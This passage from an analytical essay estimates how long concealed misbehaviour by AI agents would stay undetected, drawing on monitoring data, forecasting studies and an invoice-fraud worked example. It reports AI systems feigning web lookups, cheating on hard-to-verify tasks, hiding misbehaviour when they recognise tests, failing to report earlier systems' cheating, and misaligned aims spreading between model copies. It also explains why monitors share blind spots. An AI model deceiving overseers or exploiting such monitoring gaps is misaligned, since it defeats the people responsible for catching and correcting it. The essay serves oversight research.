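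A developer can record everything an AI agent does, so monitors can see far more of its conduct than an employer sees of a bookkeeper's. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews the work of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion, according to SecurityBrief. A developer can also search old records for a problem that nobody knew about at the time.

But records shorten the lag only if someone examines them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models without permission. The route they used had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The offenders were people rather than AIs, but Anthropic needed a tip to find them even though they were using its own systems.

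Developers can also repeat a test as often as they like. They have to choose the tests carefully, because searching for failures can exaggerate how common they are. Anthropic warns that the rates in its audits are only rough, since the auditors looked for interesting failures.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, avoided that problem by using ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Employers can't rerun last year's work with a job applicant in place to see what the applicant would have done.

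The method would have revealed one new kind of misbehavior before users encountered it. In what the researchers call calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. This is limited evidence, because the behavior was fairly common and the researchers checked whether the method would have caught it only after it was discovered.

Their forecasts of how often misbehavior would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2. A sample of 10,000 replies would have a 16 percent chance of including at least one case at the predicted rate, but a 97 percent chance at the actual rate. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as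 for the previous model, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

Even if a model has no privacy, its users' privacy limits which conversations researchers can study. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business customers and people who had not agreed to share their data. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. A fault that appeared only when a model read a company's documents would be missing from their sample.

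Finally, researchers can examine the calculations inside a model, which might expose a fault that its outputs never show, but nobody can yet rely on this method. In the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast by a small group of researchers, the tools for this are still too weak to show whether a model has really adopted its intended goals, according to *The Secret Agenda* (2025).

### When every check has the same blind spot

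Running more tasks doesn't help if the monitor can't recognize the fault at all. If there is a one in three chance that a fault is of that kind, the chance of an exposure in 100,000 tasks falls from 63 to 42 percent, and more tasks can't raise it above 67 percent. That ceiling is *p* in the formula. Raising it requires a different kind of check, because running more tasks only reduces *m*.

Adding monitors helps if they make different mistakes. If five monitors each miss 20 percent of faults and their errors are independent, all five miss only 0.03 percent. If they all miss the same faults, adding the other four doesn't lower the 20 percent miss rate.

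AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong.

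The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20 percent received none, which is the share expected with five or six independent employers.

Some of that agreement was not error, since weak applicants should expect several rejections and some employers happened to draw the same model. But monitors could also agree for understandable reasons. If an agent's false report is convincing, every competent monitor may accept it.

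Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and warns that this is happening just as people rely more on AI for oversight. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that both tended to be wrong about the same things, and that the overlap remained with more advanced versions.

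These studies involve exam questions, job applications and grading. They suggest that shared blind spots in monitoring are likely, but they can't show how large those blind spots are.

A monitor that raises few or no serious alerts is therefore hard to interpret. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's system checked tens of millions of coding agent runs over five months without a real alert at the highest severity. Even 10 million runs without such an alert would make a true rate above about 3 in 10 million unlikely. But this bound applies only to misbehavior the monitor can recognize.

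### Why an AI agent could be harder to catch

A model that recognizes tests may hide its misbehavior during them. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test. It labeled 99 to 100 percent of ordinary test transcripts as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled about 5 percent of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of replayed ones. Testing models on replayed real conversations could therefore remove much of this problem, at least for chatbots.

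Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agents' software tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair wrongly chose the imitation only 12 percent of the time. When the imitator could use the original conversation, the matching code and other records, the judging model chose the imitation almost 50 percent of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. An outside evaluator without those records would find it harder to build such a convincing test.

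Misbehavior may also be concentrated in work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems cheat and cut corners mostly on large or difficult tasks, especially ones that a program can't easily verify. For example, a monitor might catch half of the cheating on easy tasks but only 1 percent on hard ones. If 90 percent of tasks were easy, it would catch about 45 percent of all cheating by an agent that cheated equally often on both kinds, but only 1 percent if the agent cheated only on hard tasks.

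The monitor also has to be strong enough to detect misbehavior. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. This is a problem for monitoring a developer's most capable model, because the developer has no stronger model to use as the monitor.

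Developers also can't rely on AI agents to report one another as human colleagues sometimes do. According to Redwood Research, AI systems that continue a project typically don't mention cheating by an earlier system, even to a user who would obviously want to know. Redwood suggests that the later system may itself be misaligned, or that the earlier system's written account may have persuaded it.

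Losing such tips may matter less than it seems. Employee tips started about 24 percent of ACFE's cases. Without them, and with every other channel unchanged, the median time to detection would rise from 12 months to about 16. People who work with an agent could also still report its misbehavior.

Rare triggers are a bigger obstacle before release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that a model might pursue a dangerous aim only when it has wide access to real systems. An audit might never create those conditions. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

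Once the model is released, the lag depends heavily on how much people use it. If it handles a billion tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks happens 100 times a day. If people notice and report one failure in 1,000, the median time to detection is about a week. For a model that handles 100,000 tasks a day inside the developer's own company, the same assumptions give a median of about 190 years.

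### Should we measure the lag in months or tasks?

Calendar time works reasonably well for comparing bookkeepers because they work at broadly similar speeds, but it can be misleading for an AI agent that does a year of bookkeeping in a few days.

In this example, the bookkeeper handles 50 invoices a day, 250 days a year, and the AI agent handles 5,000 a day. Both falsify one invoice in 100, and each false invoice costs $200. The bookkeeper's fraud lasts 12 months, the median in ACFE's survey. The agent's monitor recognizes one false invoice in 1,000, so each invoice the agent handles has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the agent.

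| | Bookkeeper | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median working days before detection | 250 | 14 |
| Invoices handled by then | 12,500 | 69,300 |
| False invoices | 125 | 693 |
| Loss | $25,000 | $138,600 |

The employer catches the agent about 18 times sooner but loses more than five times as much, so comparing only the two lags would make the agent look like the smaller problem.

Shared blind spots make the loss much larger. If there is a one-in-three chance that the monitor can't recognize the agent's method, *p* is two-thirds. An agent that escapes detection for a year falsifies 12,500 invoices and costs its employer $2.5 million. These undetected cases are a third of all cases but account for about 86 percent of the expected loss in the first year.

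The number of tasks completed before detection is a better way to compare agents that work at different speeds, if the checks apply to each task. If the main check is a monthly audit, calendar time determines the lag, and a faster agent does more damage between audits. Victims care most about harm, but it is harder to estimate in advance. A single break-in at another company may do more damage than thousands of false invoices.

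Calendar time still matters after an alert, because people need time to decide what to do. If the employer in the example took a day to confirm the alert and left the agent running, the agent would falsify another 50 invoices.

### What do forecasters expect?

Published forecasts tend to address whether AI systems will hide misbehavior, not how many months it would stay hidden. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives a 25 percent chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts will be scheming, or secretly plotting against their creators. He is estimating how likely scheming is, so his figure can't replace *p* or *m* in the formula.

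Some safety judgments imply that misbehavior would be detected soon after it began. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The formula suggests that a few weeks without finding a fault are weak evidence that none exists. Even in the fastest setting, 87 percent of hidden faults would still be undetected after six weeks. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault should lower that only to about 9 percent if none had been found by then. METR's argument works better for the risk METR was assessing, because a catastrophe would be hard to miss.

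Redwood Research is less reassured by a lack of detected misbehavior. It considers the risk that a misaligned aim could spread from one copy of a model to others, for instance if one copy altered the instructions or memory files that the others read. It largely agrees with Anthropic that people would notice Claude Mythos attempting this "pretty quickly", because the model isn't good enough at long-term planning and stealth. But it expects that protection to disappear soon as models improve.

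AI 2027 also predicts that AI behavior will become harder to audit as systems surpass human abilities. If so, today's detection lags, mostly days or weeks, would be a poor guide to later ones. But the replayed conversations and simulated tools at OpenAI suggest that monitoring could improve at the same pace.

How soon concealed misbehavior is caught depends largely on whether models make clumsy attempts before skillful ones. If they do, developers can catch the early attempts and improve their checks before the models become much better at hiding. But Redwood Research argues that a misaligned model without a good opportunity might not try at all. The chance of detection would then stay close to zero until the model acted, and a long period without incidents would be weak evidence about what it might do later.
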